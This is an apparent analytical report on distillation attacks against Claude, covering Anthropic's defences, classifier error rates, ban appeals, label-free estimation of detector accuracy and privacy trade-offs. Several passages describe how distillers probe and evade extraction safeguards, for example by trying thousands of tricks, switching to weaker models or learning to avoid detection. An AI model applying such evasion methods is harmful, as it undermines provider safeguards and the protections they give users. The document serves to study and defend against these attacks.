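The Straits Times reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. These tokens are the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which distillers value most. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that on some days the amount was too small to measure.

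A distiller could train on final answers, or use Claude to clean data it already has, without affecting this figure. If Anthropic counts only the extraction it detects, a distiller could also lower the figure by learning to avoid detection.

Some of the extraction has probably moved to other models. CNN Chile reports that Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded its attacks, and switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model.

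#### Where the gains came from

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of defence: controls on reasoning data, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and measures against persistent abusers.

Anthropic's controls on reasoning data don't require it to identify anyone, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists several. API accounts opened since 31 August can't edit certain parts of the earlier conversation when they use Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read reasoning from recent models. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can reuse the resulting reasoning.

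The classifier has an advantage over resale detectors because attempts to extract reasoning are often visible in the request itself. One laboratory tried 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, which gives a provider thousands of labelled examples. Anthropic also had internal and external teams attack the filters, then closed the gaps they found.

The distillation classifier works in two stages. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system of this type, built to stop users from persuading Claude to give dangerous answers. A probe that needs little computation reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system adds about 1% to computing costs. Two stages can keep the error rate low. For example, if the probe escalated 5% of honest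 requests and the second stage wrongly blocked 2% of those, the system would block 0.1% of honest requests.

Account profiling belongs to the third part. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic links accounts by signals such as similar wording, payment methods and request rhythm, and limits or bans those that persist. None of these reports gives a separate figure for profiling, and CNN Chile dates the drop in extraction to the introduction of a classifier. The 90–99% figure is therefore good evidence that protecting reasoning and training classifiers on known attacks work, but weak evidence that unsupervised profiling works.

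#### What a 0.1% error rate means for a customer

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* applies the 0.1% figure to account bans, whereas CNN Chile describes it as the share of legitimate requests that the filters may block. The difference matters to heavy users because, at 0.1% per request, a developer whose coding agent sends 500 requests a day would have one request blocked every two days on average.

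These errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same kind of request tends to cause the same mistake. If they were independent, the chance that the same developer had ten blocked requests in one day would be about one in six billion, and a rule that banned accounts after ten blocks would be safe. But a regression test with one prompt that trips the filter will trip it on every run. In the Hacker News thread, another user reported that an agent working on tax forms had been marked for "reasoning extraction". An agent that handles tax forms all day could trigger the same error repeatedly and look like persistent abuse.

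Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, in areas where it estimates that the filters' error rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated probing expensive for distillers, but honest customers also pay when the filters block their requests by mistake.

#### Outside checks and other providers

KultureGeek stresses that these are Anthropic's own measurements, not an independent audit. Anthropic expects that it and the operators will keep adapting to each other, and says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences. The figures therefore show how the system performs against operators who have barely begun to adapt.

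OpenAI, Google and the cloud platforms do not appear to have published comparable error rates. Google has reported an attack that used more than 100,000 prompts, and OpenAI has said that it bans suspected distillers, but neither disclosure includes how often honest customers were flagged. Figures from several companies would also help show whether extraction has fallen overall, because operators split their traffic between Anthropic's API, cloud platforms and other providers.

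### What appeals reveal

Appeals are the closest thing to a public record of mistaken bans. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, cites figures from Anthropic's transparency report for the first half of 2026. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 succeeded. These figures cover bans for every reason, not only distillation.

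About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, but only 0.37% of all bans were reversed. If reviewers judged every appeal correctly and every user who didn't appeal deserved the ban, 0.37% of bans were mistakes. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the share would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million bans. The true share could be much closer to 0.37%, since people who open accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal each ban.

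Appeals are also an unreliable test of innocence. Anthropic doesn't serve mainland China, but Chinese users have shared an appeal template in which the writer claims to be an American on a business trip, and at least one recovered an old account with it. 袁 reports that others waited months for an answer, while one user regained access with a single sentence saying that he used Claude for coding. Another was banned because Anthropic's system judged that he was under 18. These are stories that users told online, but they suggest that the success of an appeal may depend as much on the letter as on the account.

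According to Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, about 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom the company later found to have broken its usage policies or commercial terms. 袁 calculates this as $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers violations of all kinds, but it shows that the base rate depends on whether a provider counts accounts or revenue, since a tiny fraction of accounts can bring in a noticeable share of revenue. A provider that bans those accounts gives up that income. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

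### Estimating success without labels

A provider always knows what share of accounts its detector flags. If F is that share, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then F = b × d + (1 − b) × f, which gives

b = (F − f) / (d − f).

In the opening example, the detector flags 1,450 of a million accounts, so F is 0.145%. With d at 90% and f at 0.1%, the formula recovers the 500 abusive accounts. But if the provider knows only that f is below 0.1%, there could be anywhere from 500 to about 1,600 abusive accounts, and the precision could be anywhere from 31% to 100%. A published false-alarm rate of "below 0.1%" therefore doesn't show whether most of the flagged accounts are abusive.

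#### Planted campaigns

A provider can measure the detection rate by having staff or a contractor run campaigns and counting how many the detector finds, as Khilar did in simulation. If the detector catches 36 of 40 planted campaigns, its estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 97%.

A test with planted campaigns only measures how well the detector catches the kinds of campaign the testers thought of. Khilar's two-scale test caught most undisguised maths campaigns but few padded ones, so its average detection rate would depend on how many of each he had planted. Testers who know the detector may also avoid its blind spots without meaning to, so the test is fairer if a contractor who hasn't seen the detector buys the accounts and writes the prompts. The provider needs to remove the planted traffic from its baseline afterwards.

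#### Random audits

Reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts gives an estimate of precision. If 31 of 100 are abusive, the true precision is probably between 23% and 41%. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged accounts mixed together, without knowing which is which. This matters because researchers in the Twitter study described earlier also labelled between 12% and 25% of the accounts in their control groups as fraudulent.

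Finding what the detector missed is much harder. The example leaves 50 abusive accounts among 998,550 unflagged ones, so a random audit of 1,000 would most likely find none. The provider could instead audit accounts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 30 of the 50 missed accounts are among the 10,000 with the next-highest scores. A random audit of 1,000 of these would find about three, and multiplying by ten gives the correct estimate of 30 for that group.

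Finding no abuse in a sample of 1,000 of the other 988,550 accounts is consistent with an abuse rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, the detector would have missed nearly 3,000 abusive accounts, more than six times as many as it caught.

An audit also needs evidence beyond the log that the detector saw, because a reviewer with only that log can't tell a distiller from a benchmark team any better than the detector can. Test purchases can confirm that an account serves a relay, and customers can explain what an unusual job is for, but no similar check exists for most suspected distillation.

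#### Overlap between two detectors

If two detectors use unrelated evidence, the overlap between their results indicates how many abusive accounts both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose links between payment details expose 200 abusive accounts, a prompt detector finds 150, and 60 accounts appear on both lists. The prompt detector found 60 of the 200, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all abusive accounts, the total is about 150 / 0.3 = 500. Together the lists contain 290 accounts, which leaves about 210 undiscovered.

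Careless operators are easy to find by any method, so the two lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The total of 500 in this example is therefore better read as a minimum, provided that investigators have confirmed the accounts on both lists.

#### Bounds on the abusive share

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* cites a method by Herley that bounds the abusive share of mixed traffic without labels. This is possible because abuse can add requests to a category but can't remove any, so when a category makes up a smaller share of traffic than expected, the shortfall indicates how much abuse has been added to the other categories.

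Suppose 25% of honest requests include an image, but only 20% of all requests on a free tier do. Honest traffic can then make up at most 20/25, or 80%, of the total, so at least 20% must be abusive. The abusive share is exactly 20% if no abusive requests contain images, and higher if some do.

The bound doesn't identify any account, and it is only as reliable as the 25% figure. A provider would have to estimate that figure from verified customers, who may send more images than honest hobbyists. The method also gives no upper limit on abuse, because abusive traffic with the same mixture as honest traffic doesn't change any category's share. It would therefore barely detect resold access used by ordinary people.

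### What to do with a flagged account

Checking flagged accounts for a second signal can make the list much more precise. Suppose half of the 450 abusive accounts show the signal, but only 1% of the 1,000 honest ones do. Keeping only the accounts that show it leaves 225 abusive accounts and ten honest ones. This raises precision from 31% to 96%, but the provider loses half of the abusive accounts it had found.

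The improvement depends on the two signals making independent errors. If the 1,000 honest accounts are mostly benchmark teams, and half of them also show the second signal, 225 abusive and 500 honest accounts remain, and precision is still 31%. Timing is a poor second signal when the first is based on prompts, because a benchmark team may also use a dispatcher. A payment card linked to earlier fraud, or a random string from a test purchase that appears in the account's log, would be much less likely to flag the same honest accounts.

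How sure the provider needs to be depends on the cost of each error. If a wrongful ban does harm C and leaving an abusive account active does harm L, a ban is worthwhile when the probability of abuse exceeds

C / (C + L).

If wrongly banning a customer is 20 times as harmful as failing to ban an abuser, the provider should be at least 95% sure before banning. A ban can stop the business of a company whose product runs on the API, while the owner of a free account opened yesterday would lose little, so the same evidence can justify different responses.

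Milder responses have a smaller C and can come earlier. A provider might hold a suspected account to its past average volume while it investigates. This limit could let an established company continue its normal work, but it would leave a new account opened for a campaign with almost no allowance. Anthropic already uses stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

The next step is identity verification, but it doesn't rule out resale. Anthropic has asked some users for a passport or driving licence since April 2026, and sellers on Telegram soon advertised accounts that had already passed the check, according to 袁. An operator can also verify an account honestly and then resell it. When the customer is a company, asking what the traffic is for can be more useful. KIberblick advises companies to keep separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, and to record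 which process sent each request, so that they have evidence if a provider accuses them.

The provider has good reason to act quickly, since Khilar's student model made most of its gain from the first week of a campaign. But 24 hours is a short time for a company with staff on holiday and a product in use to search its logs and answer an accusation. The provider can limit the account immediately and give the customer several days to respond before banning it permanently.

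An appeal is of little use if the customer doesn't know what was flagged. A notice that names the key, the dates and the kind of activity would let an honest company trace the flag to a benchmark run or discover that somebody stole the key. It would also show an abusive operator which account the provider noticed, but the ban reveals that anyway, and the notice would not disclose the score or the threshold. A reviewer who did not make the original decision should read the reply, and the provider can use the outcome to correct the baseline.

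### The privacy cost

To find 500 abusive accounts among a million, a provider has to profile the other 999,500 too. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, which shows how much such records contain. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that, to one user on X, this sounded like Anthropic announcing that it could easily de-anonymize its users.

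The case for profiling is mainly about safety. Anthropic argues that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. CNN Chile reports that a US government centre rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable openly released model for cyber operations, and that Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. Customers also benefit when a provider notices that their keys have been stolen. But almost all the customers whose records the provider searches are innocent, and most can't tell what it infers from their use. Shao accuses Anthropic of a double standard, since AI laboratories use huge amounts of other people's data to build their own models.

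Providers can reduce the intrusion by checking payment and timing data before prompts. Links between payment details use records that the provider needs for billing, and Khilar's timing methods use only two timestamps per request. A person would then read prompts only for accounts that those checks had flagged. This protects the content of most conversations, but it would catch fewer distillers who use separate cards and one worker per key.

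Embeddings and topic fingerprints made from prompts still describe what a person works on, so they protect privacy less than they appear to. Pham and colleagues' matching of anonymous coding conversations suggests that a stored profile can identify its owner even after the provider has removed the name. A provider that profiles everyone can at least delete the profiles of unflagged accounts after a few weeks. Khilar's detectors need recent history to set their thresholds, but most of it can be weekly totals and scores with no account attached.
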